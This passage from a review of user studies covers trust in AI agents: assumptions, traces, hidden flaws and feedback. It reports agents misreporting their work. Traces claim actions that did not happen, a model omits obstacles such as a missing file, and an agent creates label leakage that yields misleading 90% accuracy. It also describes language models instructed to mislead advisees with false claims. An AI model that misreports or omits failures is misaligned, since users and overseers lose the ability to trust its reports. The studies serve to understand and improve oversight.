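Stating the assumption lets the teacher check it against what they know about the class. Stating the alternative shows how much a wrong assumption would cost, here up to $300 for the children. A general statement of confidence would do neither. The agent could truthfully report that it was 99% sure of the price, having read it on the website, and the teacher would still have the wrong tickets.

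### One result or several

*Agentic Path Maps* also tested whether people interpret a result differently when they can see alternative analyses. The researchers recruited 48 novice analysts who knew some statistics but could not have worked out all the alternatives themselves. Each considered two questions: whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs, and whether group size affects a capuchin monkey group's chance of winning a fight. For each question, the researchers had nine defensible analyses based on experts' choices, with results ranging from a negative effect to a positive one.

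Participants first marked their best guess and a range of plausible values on a scale. They then looked at results the researchers described as AI-generated, and marked their beliefs again with the results out of sight. For one question, they saw only the analysis with the lowest or highest result. For the other, they saw either all nine analyses or just those with the lowest, middle and highest results, in a chart showing the choices behind each.

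| Measure | Change with several results | Standardised effect | Probability of a change in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice on an extreme result | −0.28 | −0.63 | 99.9% |
| Distance of final guess from the middle result | −0.95 standard units | −0.38 | 96% |
| Width of the final range, as a share of the scale | +0.02 | 0.09 | 74% |
| Time spent reviewing | +138 seconds | 0.96 | almost 100% |
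| Mental load from the task itself (1–9) | +0.67 | 0.40 | 99% |
| Mental load from the display (1–9) | +0.41 | 0.31 | 95% |
| Productive mental effort (1–9) | +0.18 | 0.17 | 82% |

Suppose a participant's first guess is 0 and the extreme result is 10. A fall of 0.28 in weight of advice puts the final guess 2.8 points closer to 0, which is a large change for about two extra minutes of reading.

However, the study's design makes some of this change likely. The single result was always extreme, whereas a real agent's result might fall anywhere in the range. The displays with several results always included the middle one, and five participants described settling on it. Someone who goes straight to the middle number will put less weight on the extremes even if they don't understand why the analyses disagree. The task had no correct answer, so the study can't show whether people ended up closer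 to the truth. The researchers also dropped some extreme values of weight of advice, which they had not planned when they registered the study.

More troubling, people's ranges were on average hardly wider after they saw conflicting results than after a single result, even though they had just seen that defensible analyses could disagree about the direction of the effect. The researchers had expected conflicting results to make people less certain, but the evidence for this was weak. People changed their best guess more than their sense of how far off it could be.

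Showing nine results instead of three lowered weight of advice by another 0.08 and added about 26 seconds. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, and the uncertainty interval for every difference between three and nine included zero. Three results may be enough, but the study was too small to establish that.

Few participants came up with alternatives themselves. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific change, such as adding a particular variable. Ten more wanted to change the variables or the statistical model but didn't say how. One of them said, "I think I would maybe try different analysis approaches?" The participants had some training in statistics and had just spent several minutes on the analysis, so a teacher who has never heard of residents' tickets is even less likely to ask about them.

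About two-thirds of participants preferred the display with several results. One wanted the AI to also say which analysis it recommended, but keep the others visible in case of disagreement.

### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

A bare answer can also affect whether people are willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some also had access to answers from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that this model almost always got wrong.

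| Experiment | Money at stake | Questions declined without AI | Questions declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% |

In the first four experiments, participants chose whether to consult the AI. In experiment 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and the effect was about the same.

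People with access to AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Across the groups with no money at stake, they were correct 9.2% of the time, while people without AI were correct 27.5% of the time. So on at least 18 questions in every 100, the AI replaced a correct answer that people would have given on their own.

The researchers measured confidence only in experiment 2. Average confidence rose from 37.7 to 73.5 out of 100 when money was at stake, and from 29.6 to 75.9 when nothing was.

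Participants with money at stake gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering was worthwhile only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. Under these rules in experiment 2, people with AI got 17% of questions right and 81% wrong and declined 2%, for an average loss of about 38 cents over six questions. People without AI got 33% right and declined 21%, for an average loss of about 8 cents. The money reduced how often people consulted the AI, from 5.4 of the six questions to 4.9, but most still answered questions they should have left blank.

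Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was nearly always wrong, the drop in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. Judged by the outcome, that is true, but the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. Someone used to getting good answers from AI might reasonably have trusted these answers too. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered most of the six questions correctly, although all three failed on the hardest. People with access to an AI system that is usually right should say "I don't know" less often. We therefore can't learn from these experiments how much harm a reliable system does.

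The study also had no group that saw the same wrong answers with context, such as "I found no description of the uniform and am guessing". It compared a chatbot's answer with no answer, so missing context may be only part of the cause. In the medical experiment described earlier, first-person doubt recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost to wrong answers, which suggests context could help here too.

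### Finished work with a hidden flaw

An agent's conclusion often comes with a finished piece of work, which can make the conclusion look better supported than it is. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, the think-aloud study described earlier, the 20 professionals had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company. The dataset didn't record who had left, as the instructions pointed out, so participants had to find a reasonable substitute.

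Left to itself, the agent tended to invent the missing record from the same data it then used to make predictions. For example, it might label everyone who works long hours and attends few meetings as a leaver, then train a model to predict these labels from hours and meetings. This error, which data scientists call label leakage, would make the model seem over 90% accurate, even though it had learned only the agent's own rule and nothing about who really leaves.

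Fifteen participants submitted a notebook with a trained model, and 11 of the notebooks had the flaw. None of those 11 participants noticed it, including four whom the researchers classed as experts. An accuracy score of 90% lacks context if the reader doesn't know how the agent defined a leaver. Anyone could have read the definition in the notebook's code.

People who delegated more understood less of the result. Participants who scored high on understanding had completed 30% of the required work on average, compared with 76% for the rest. Two designers submitted complete notebooks but scored zero on questions about what they had made. One of them had asked the agent whether the work met all the requirements, but this didn't reveal the leakage.

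The evidence that delegation makes the work itself less valid is weaker. Notebooks by people with high understanding scored 62% for validity and the other notebooks scored 51%, but with so few participants this difference could easily be chance. The researchers present their findings as hypotheses to test. The time limit probably made things worse, since job applicants who took the original test had several days.

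A second task, in which participants reviewed a flawed notebook without AI help, suggests that putting the relevant facts on the page may not be enough. More than half the participants caught most of the errors that were visible in the text itself. The notebook also discussed what a negative correlation would mean, although the correlations it reported were practically zero (−0.005). Nobody caught this error, which they could only have found by comparing the sentence with the number.

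Programmers can also mistake a passed test for proof that the code is right. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. Participants were warned in the instructions that these tests covered only basic functions, but they still handed in 43 of 71 defective programs without fixing the defect. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

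In one task, the program was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a $50 charge and a $50 refund would have seen a balance of $50 instead of zero. Running the supplied example again would have shown nothing wrong. Participants usually did try some check of their own:

- They went beyond the supplied tests in 65 of the 71 cases.
- They produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35.
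- They recognised the defect from that evidence in 30.
- They fixed it in 26 of those 30, and fixed two more by other routes.

The largest drop was from programmers who checked something to those who checked the right thing. A report that "all tests pass" doesn't help them choose what to check, whereas with "all tests pass, but none of them includes a refund" they know what to try next. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future systems highlight untested requirements in this way, but they didn't test this suggestion.

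### The full record of a run

An agent can supply context by showing the user everything it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines this approach in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that browses the web and runs code. It displays a trace containing its plan, each action and the reason for it, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

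In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. In one, a real version of the aquarium problem, the agent had to work out how much a family with two adults and children aged 5 and 2 would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they went four times a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

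The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Two participants noticed, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The assumption seems to have come from the design of the website. The agent consistently treated the user as a non-resident at the Seattle Aquarium, where visitors have to tick a box to claim residency, and as a resident at the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page. A user who knew what the agent had assumed for one attraction would have guessed wrong about the other.

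Some choices had no right answer that the agent could have found. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and of the three participants who noticed this, one wanted the calculation to use the average price, one the highest price and one only weekend prices.

Participants found the traces long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. The traces could also be wrong. One participant read in a trace that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, but the basket contained only two.

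The second study replaced the trace with three kinds of summary, though participants could still open the full trace. They had to decide whether the agent's answer to a question was correct.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 6.5 min |
| A short text with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 min |
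| A list of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 min |

Each kind of summary came with different questions, so some of the differences between summaries may reflect how hard the questions were. The participants' explanations are more informative, because those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. One thought it logical that the agent had visited the right website and its staff directory. Plausible plans may have misled users in the same way in *Plan-Then-Execute*, and a flowchart shows little except the plan. The list of requirements and assumptions showed more clearly what the agent had failed to find, although some people had trouble relating it to the agent's actions.

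For the third study, the researchers built a display that linked such a list to the relevant parts of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new display and 271 seconds with the ordinary trace.

But they didn't catch more errors. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with the new display and 11 of 24 with the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the trace, and the whole difference comes from two right answers that participants rejected when using the trace. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the trace.

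The green ticks beside the requirements may explain the extra confidence. The researchers based the ticks on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent mistakenly reported as met still got a tick. With 12 participants, these figures are rough, but they suggest that well-organised context can make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Choices shown while the agent works

Users can also see an agent's choices while it is still working. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces Sidecar, a side panel that monitors an agent's run as it happens. Under the heading "Decisions worth reviewing", it lists choices the agent made that the user didn't specify. For example, if someone asks for a tool to organise a shared dinner, Sidecar might list the formula the agent chose for the number of dishes per guest. It also suggests ideas to explore and has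 a chat window for questions, but it can't change the agent's work.

Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with Sidecar and one without. Half of them made short videos and half built small web tools. Their ratings on a seven-point scale differed considerably:

| Median rating | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Considered alternatives they would not have thought of | 4.0 | 6.0 |
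| Felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

All three differences were statistically significant. Participants also spent less of their waiting time away from the agent's tab, 13% compared with 35%.

The evidence that Sidecar helped people notice gaps in their instructions comes from interviews. One participant said it revealed "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about". Six participants described discovering unwanted choices while the agent was still working, when they could stop it or plan a correction. This would have helped the teacher in the aquarium example, because the assumption about residency did no harm until the agent bought the tickets.

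Some of the extra mental effort went into thinking about the task, which participants welcomed. The rest went into working out what a suggestion meant and how it related to the agent's work. One designer with no coding background saw comments about an algorithm, which she was happy to leave to the agent, when she wanted to know where it had got the font and spacing. Another participant was still following up one suggestion when the next seemed about to appear.

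Pu and colleagues didn't measure whether the videos or web tools were better, and five participants gave novelty as a reason for their interest. Because Sidecar combined the list of choices with a chat window and suggestions, the ratings can't show how much the list contributed. The study supports the idea that people will look at an agent's unstated choices if these are short and close at hand, but it doesn't show that looking at them improves people's decisions.

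### Obstacles that go unreported

Most of these displays rely on the agent's own record of its work. If the agent leaves out a problem, even a user who reads the whole report carefully may have no reason to suspect one.

Newer models are not always better in this respect. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol followed in November 2026. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

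Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to add up a year's expenses from twelve monthly files, but the March file is missing. The agent adds up the other eleven and reports a total of £48,200. The total looks plausible and the arithmetic is correct, so the bookkeeper has little reason to count the files. The agent could keep the bookkeeper from mistaking this for the full year's total by adding, "The March file was missing, so this covers eleven months."

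OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Developers could also rely less on the model's account by having the software that runs the agent automatically add failures to the report, since it can often detect a missing file or a page that didn't load. The software would have to leave out failures that the agent later got around, or the user would have another long trace to read.

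### The time that context takes

People use agents to save time, and reading about assumptions and alternatives takes some of that time. The extra 138 seconds in the *Agentic Path Maps* experiment would add up to nearly four hours a week for someone who gives an agent a hundred tasks a week. In the programming experiment, participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge that checking everything would defeat the purpose of delegating.

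For a single important task, though, the time is easy to justify. If the teacher's time is worth $30 an hour, 138 seconds of reading costs $1.15. Buying the wrong tickets for 50 children costs $300 at the invented price difference above, so reading the context is worthwhile if it has more than about a 0.4% chance of preventing that mistake. For a choice of meeting room, the conclusion alone is enough.

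A more serious objection is that people may spend the time and still miss the mistake. In the last Magentic-UI study, they still missed 11 of 24 wrong answers. The better-organised display also left them more confident in their mistakes. More context would probably not have helped.

Choosing the context carefully seems more promising. An assumption is worth reporting if a different one would noticeably change the result and the user may know something about it that the agent doesn't. The children's residency meets both conditions, while the order in which the agent opened the aquarium's web pages meets neither. An agent can often test the first condition itself, for example by looking up the price for non-residents. For the second, it has to guess about the user, and that guess can be wrong, as with the designer who cared about fonts but not algorithms. An agent that remembered the school's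 address might guess better, but it still wouldn't know about a pupil who lives across the state line.

None of these studies tested whether users catch more mistakes with a short, selective report than with a bare conclusion. For the aquarium tickets, the short report could be a single sentence: "This price assumes that all 50 children live in the state, and non-residents pay $6 more each." It takes a few seconds to read, but the agent has to show it to the teacher before buying the tickets.

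## How users correct misplaced trust, and why it is slow

The teacher who bought residents' tickets learned of the agent's mistake only because the aquarium staff asked where the children lived. Otherwise, the teacher would probably have trusted the agent with the next trip. Researchers use the term outcome feedback for learning afterwards whether a result was right. Without it, users may keep trusting an unreliable agent because they never see its errors. Users who have watched an agent fail may also stay wary long after it has started working well, even with feedback on every result.

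### An adviser that was always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice that an AI adviser keeps giving them bad advice. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge (for example, whether the Earth or a billiard ball is smoother for its size) and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The adviser was usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, using false claims if necessary.

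The adviser built a track record over the first four conversations by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers counted how often participants switched. Some participants saw the right answer after each conversation, while others never saw it.

| Experiment | Right answers shown? | Switched when the adviser had always been right | Had been right half the time | Had always been wrong |
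|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 (263 online participants) | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

The last question was one that participants felt unsure about in the first two experiments and sure about in the other two, so the percentages are comparable only within a row or within one experiment. (Experiments 3 and 4 also included groups with other kinds of adviser, which the table leaves out.)

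When participants didn't see the right answers, the adviser's record made no significant difference. This evidence comes from experiments 2 and 3, because experiment 4 gave everyone feedback. Experiment 3 is the better test, because the researchers randomly chose who got feedback and because participants were on average 95% sure of their last answer, which was correct. Nearly half of them still abandoned that answer when an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row disagreed.

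Feedback helped a great deal but didn't fully protect people from following bad advice. In experiment 1, 61% of participants adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question, even though they had just learned that it was wrong on all four earlier ones. They had been only about 21% confident in their own answers, and the researchers estimated that around 40% would have switched by chance. Yet participants rated their likelihood of following this adviser in real life at 2.5 out of 7, so they relied on it more than their stated trust would suggest.

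Participants without feedback could partly tell good advice from bad. In the first four conversations of experiment 2, when the adviser disagreed with them, they adopted the always-right adviser's answer 83% of the time and the always-wrong adviser's answer 53% of the time. Yet they still trusted the always-wrong adviser on the last question as much as anyone else did. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

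The design also kept participants from judging an adviser by whether it agreed with what they already knew, as real users often can. Every adviser agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, always on questions where the participant felt confident. Half of those confident answers were wrong, so to the participant an adviser that was always right looked much like one that was always wrong. Earlier studies found that people can sometimes judge human advisers without feedback, partly by checking the advice against their own knowledge. An accountant who knows how invoices work could catch a bad agent this way. The result applies best to subjects the user knows little about, which people also have good reason to delegate.

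A conversation with the adviser was more persuasive than a bare answer. In experiment 3, some participants saw only a one-line hint that named an answer. With feedback, 25% switched after a record of right hints and 6% after a record of wrong ones. Without feedback, 19% and 16% switched. The pattern was the same as for conversations, but switching was much less common. Self-rated expertise did not predict resistance to the conversational advisers, but a liking for effortful thinking did.

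### Trust that starts high

Jones and colleagues found little sign that people begin cautiously and come to trust an adviser as its successes add up. In experiment 4, when the adviser disagreed with the participant on the first question, the language model persuaded the participant 83% of the time, and another participant acting as adviser did so 50% of the time. After four right answers in a row, the model persuaded participants 90% of the time, which was not a significant increase. (An unplanned comparison that accounted for how often the adviser was arguing for the correct answer did find a rise, from 74% to 90%.) After a mixed record, the model persuaded them only 55% of the time. This suggests that people mostly start out trusting AI advisers and need to see errors before they trust them less.

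In *Authorship Drift* (2026), a study of 302 people writing with a language model, users' trust in the model generally rose during use, while their belief in their own ability tended to fall. Writing seldom has a right answer to check against, so the rise in trust is not evidence of better calibration.

The advisers in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were chatbots instructed to mislead, and may have been harder to recognize as unreliable than an agent that makes honest mistakes. Participants also earned nothing for accuracy and had only five short conversations. But they heard the case for each answer and could question it, whereas someone who receives only an agent's conclusion often can't see that it depended on a choice.

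### How long correction takes with occasional checks

Most users are somewhere between constant feedback and none, because they check some results and let the rest go. A simple counting model gives an idea of how quickly they could learn. Suppose an office manager's belief about an agent carries as much weight as 20 successes and 1 failure, so that the manager estimates its accuracy at 20/21, or about 95%. The agent is really right 70% of the time, perhaps because the manager has started giving it harder jobs. After each check, the manager adds the result to the count:

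estimate = (20 + successes found) / (21 + results checked).

If the manager checks n results, about 0.7n will be right, so the estimate averages (20 + 0.7n) / (21 + n). This falls to 80% after 32 checks, which takes 160 tasks if the manager checks one in five. By then the agent has made about 48 mistakes, and the manager has found about 10 of them. Getting the estimate down to 75% takes 85 checks, or 425 tasks.

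This ideal learner checks tasks at random, always recognises an error and gives every result its proper weight. Real users learn more slowly. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, participants learned the right answer after every trial and then estimated the chance that the system would get the next one right. The researchers compared these estimates with those of the same kind of counting model. To measure how much weight each person gave their starting belief, they asked beforehand what the person would believe after one right answer and after one wrong one. Someone who would drop from 80% to about 73% after one error is treating the starting belief as worth 10 observations, because 8/10 has become 8/11.

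Participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but only by about half as much as they should have under the model. If the manager also revised by half as much after each check, the estimate would take an average of about 115 checks, or more than 570 tasks, to reach 80%.

However, *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that participants didn't change their estimate at all after 67% of trials. Few people were steadily adjusting by half the ideal amount. When participants did change their estimate, the relationship between their change and the ideal one was close to one for one (0.95, compared with 0.49 across all the trials analysed). The researchers warn against concluding that people learn almost perfectly once they start to update, since the 0.95 figure leaves out every trial after which they made no change.

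Participants may sometimes have left their estimates unchanged because they were sensibly rounding. The manager's first successful check should raise the estimate by only 0.2 percentage points, which few people would bother to record, while a failed one should lower it by 4.3. Participants were more likely to change their estimates after a surprising result. But rounding seems unlikely to explain why some people never changed an estimate within any task. Their estimates were about 30 points away from the system's real accuracy at both the start and the end of a task. Other participants' estimates went from 31 points away to 21, although the feedback they saw was no more surprising.

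The manager's starting belief may also have little to do with this agent or this job. Participants carried beliefs over from one task to the next, as the first section described. Those who trusted automation more in general also started with higher estimates of accuracy, by about 8 points for each point on a five-point trust scale.

A worse problem is that users may count unchecked tasks as successes because nothing seems to have gone wrong. These experiments could not show this because everyone saw every outcome. If the manager counts unchecked tasks this way, every five tasks will appear to contain 4.7 successes on average (four unchecked, plus 0.7 from the one checked). The manager's estimate will settle at about 94%, however many tasks go by.

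### Distrust after visible errors

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues studied what happens after users see a system make errors. Participants played a betting game with a simulated question-answering system. On each of 60 items, they saw a question, the system's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right and bet between 0 and 10 cents on that judgement, then learned whether they were right and won or lost that amount. The researchers used questions with invented premises because, in an earlier version with real trivia questions, people had looked up the answers to win more money.

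For one group, the system's stated confidence was throughout a reasonable guide to whether it was right. The system was right 70% of the time, and its confidence was generally higher when it was right (45–85%) than when it was wrong (20–55%). Two other groups saw ten items like this, then five with misleading confidence, then 45 more like the first ten. Those five answers were wrong with stated confidence of at least 70% in one group, and right with stated confidence of 40% or less in the other.

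Confidently wrong answers did more damage than hesitantly right ones. People who saw confidently wrong answers bet about 5 cents on average and judged 78% of items correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the group that saw no bad items. Their bets had not recovered by the end of the game. Hesitantly right answers lowered bets less but reduced earnings nearly as much. After the bad items, people earned 4.0 cents per item if the answers had been confidently wrong, 4.2 if they had been hesitantly right, and 5.2 if there had been no bad items. An agent that hedges on good work can therefore make users worse at judging its work.

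The researchers then varied the number of confidently wrong answers:

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet, items up to 40 | Average bet, later items | Correct judgements, items up to 40 | Correct judgements, later items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
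| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

A single error had no clear lasting effect on how much money people bet, and nine errors did not lower bets further than five did. After five or more errors, people got better again at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they hardly raised their bets.

That makes the bets an imperfect measure of trust in the system. A participant could bet 10 cents that the system was wrong, so a low bet shows doubt about one's own judgement of whether the system was right. To win the most money on average, participants should have bet the full 10 cents whenever their judgement was more likely right than wrong, but even the group with no bad items didn't do this. "Slow" is also relative, since the whole session took 6.7 minutes on average and 45 items would have taken about five minutes. Dhuliawala and colleagues acknowledge that gaps between uses might dampen strong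 feelings of trust or mistrust.

Distrust also spread to other types of question. When the confidently wrong answers came only on maths questions or only on trivia, bets fell by about 0.9 cents on that type and by 0.5 cents on the other. If an agent gets a currency conversion wrong, its user may also trust it somewhat less with invoices.

### How strongly people react to errors

Later studies confirm that visible errors reduce reliance, but often only mildly. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram. People bid an average of 27 cents after seeing one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

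If the tool kept failing at the same rate, a turn with it would be worth 45 cents after one error in ten and 25 cents after five errors in ten. That is a drop of 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so doubts about their own skill probably lowered the bids as well, but the small drop in bids fits the cautious updating in the belief experiment. The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to reduce bids more than failures on complex ones, but the difference was not significant. They also say it is unclear how far research on conventional algorithms applies to modern systems, including agents.

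In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), which examined users' experiences of fluent but false answers, 49% of participants said these errors hadn't changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some of the 49% may have been wary already. Others described trusting the system less when a question was important or outside their own knowledge, which is closer to calibration than a general drop would be.

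An explanation may help trust recover faster. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment in which 38 people lost trust in a robot after it let them down. Trust returned nearly to its earlier level among those who heard the robot explain itself, but only partly recovered among the rest. However, the earlier experiments on fluent explanations are a reason for caution, since a good explanation could restore trust even if the robot had not become more dependable.

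Fixing an error doesn't necessarily earn trust. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human adviser in a simulation. In some versions the adviser overlooked an invalid course, then either found the mistake in a rule book or was told about it by an AI assistant. Every participant ended up with a correct schedule. People trusted the adviser less after a mistake, even though it was corrected, but they did not trust the AI more for catching it.

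Each participant saw only one interaction, and the AI was never wrong, so the study can't show how trust in the AI would develop over time. The AI also corrected someone else's work, whereas an agent that reports "I first misread the pack size, then corrected it" is correcting its own. By analogy with the human adviser, this honesty might reduce trust in the agent somewhat, but the study didn't test that.

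### Learning what a confidence score means

People can learn to make good use of a badly calibrated system if they find out each time whether it was right. In an experiment by Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that judgement. They had to say whether the AI was right, and found out immediately. The numbers of dots were in fact equal, so only the confidence score could help them. The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but its scores meant different things:

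| Group | When the AI was usually right | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Confidence above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Confidence above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Confidence above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Confidence below 50% | 42% | 69% |

Within 50 trials, people corrected for overconfidence and underconfidence almost perfectly. When confidence was reversed, many learned that high confidence was a bad sign, but 44% never did. In each of the other groups, less than 15% failed to learn how to interpret the confidence they saw.

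Li and Steyvers explain this with a model that splits a user's trust into two parts. Baseline trust, b, is how far the user believes the AI regardless of its score. Confidence sensitivity, w, is how much the score changes that belief. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the chance the user gives it of being right, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

At a stated confidence of 50%, the last term is zero, so v depends only on b. If w is zero, the user ignores stated confidence, and if w is negative, the user trusts the answer less as stated confidence rises. On average, participants started with b at 0.60 and w at 0.69, so they read "50% confident" as a 65% chance of being right and "90% confident" as 89%.

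After each trial, the user compares the outcome, g (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong), with the expected chance v, and adjusts both parts:

new b = b + α × (g − v)

new w = w + β × (g − v) × log(c / (1 − c)).

The learning rates α and β set how much the user adjusts after each answer, and can differ between right and wrong answers. Suppose the AI says it is 90% confident and turns out to be wrong. With the average rates for the overconfident group, this one error lowers b to about 0.19 and w to about 0.59, and the user will read the next "90%" as about 82%. If the AI had been right, the user would have read the next "90%" as about 92%. A confident error changes the user's mind more than a confident correct answer does because it is more surprising.

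By the end, baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 in the overconfident group and risen to 2.5 in the underconfident group. Participants in the reversed group who never learned ended with a sensitivity close to zero, meaning they had stopped using the score. Ignoring confidence would be reasonable with the coding agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study, whose confidence was a poor predictor of whether they had succeeded.

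This quick learning may be compatible with the slow recovery in the betting game, because the two studies measured different things. Li and Steyvers counted correct judgements, which also tended to recover in the betting game after five or more errors. The lasting damage in that game was to the size of people's bets. People may relearn fairly soon what a system's confidence means but remain reluctant to risk much on it.

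The dot experiment also offered far better conditions for learning than an agent's user has. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect learner could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. Participants saw about 25 errors in roughly nine minutes. If an agent is wrong 5% of the time and its user checks one result in five, the user will need about 2,500 tasks to see 25 errors. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing.

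### The feedback that agent users get

Jones and colleagues give several reasons why users outside the laboratory rarely get prompt, clear feedback, and all of them apply to agents. People often ask about things they don't know, so they can't recognise an error. The outcome may arrive months later, as with financial or career advice, and may depend on much besides the advice. Some questions, such as historical or political ones, may never have a decisive answer.

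How much a user can learn therefore depends on the job. A programmer can run an agent's code at once, although the tests may miss a defect. The office manager will see Harlow's delivery charge on the invoice, but won't learn that a supplier the agent never looked at was cheaper. Someone who leases a van on an agent's advice will know in three years what it cost, but not what buying one would have cost. Someone who reads a deep research report may never notice that it answered a slightly different question from the one they asked.

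Users who can't wait for the outcome can check the assumptions and evidence behind a result. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026), a theoretical paper about managers who use AI, proposes doing this early when a strategy's success won't be clear for a long time. It also warns against checks that confirm only that a result is plausible. The user deciding whether to lease the van can't yet know if leasing is right, but can compare the mileage the agent assumed with the odometer. This check is weaker feedback than the final outcome because it tests one step of the agent's work, but the user can do it before signing the lease.

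Biswas and colleagues suggest that showing users a running total of how often a system has been right might also help, since single results so often leave users' stated beliefs unchanged. They haven't tested this. For an agent, the total should include only results that someone has checked, because counting silence as success would repeat the manager's mistake.

Checking early also corrects the estimate sooner. The manager who checks one task in five needs over 160 tasks to bring the estimate below 80%. Checking each of the first 33 tasks instead would take about the same effort and get there about 130 tasks sooner. The manager would have to repeat these checks whenever the developer changed the model or the jobs became harder, because the old count would come from a different agent or different work.

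Distrust is harder to correct this way, because a user who gives up on an agent stops seeing its results. In the betting game and the dot experiment, people saw every answer and its outcome whether or not they believed the answer. A manager who goes back to ordering paper by hand after two bad deliveries gets no evidence that the agent has improved. One simple remedy is to keep giving the agent small jobs whose results are easy to check, such as finding a price the manager already knows.
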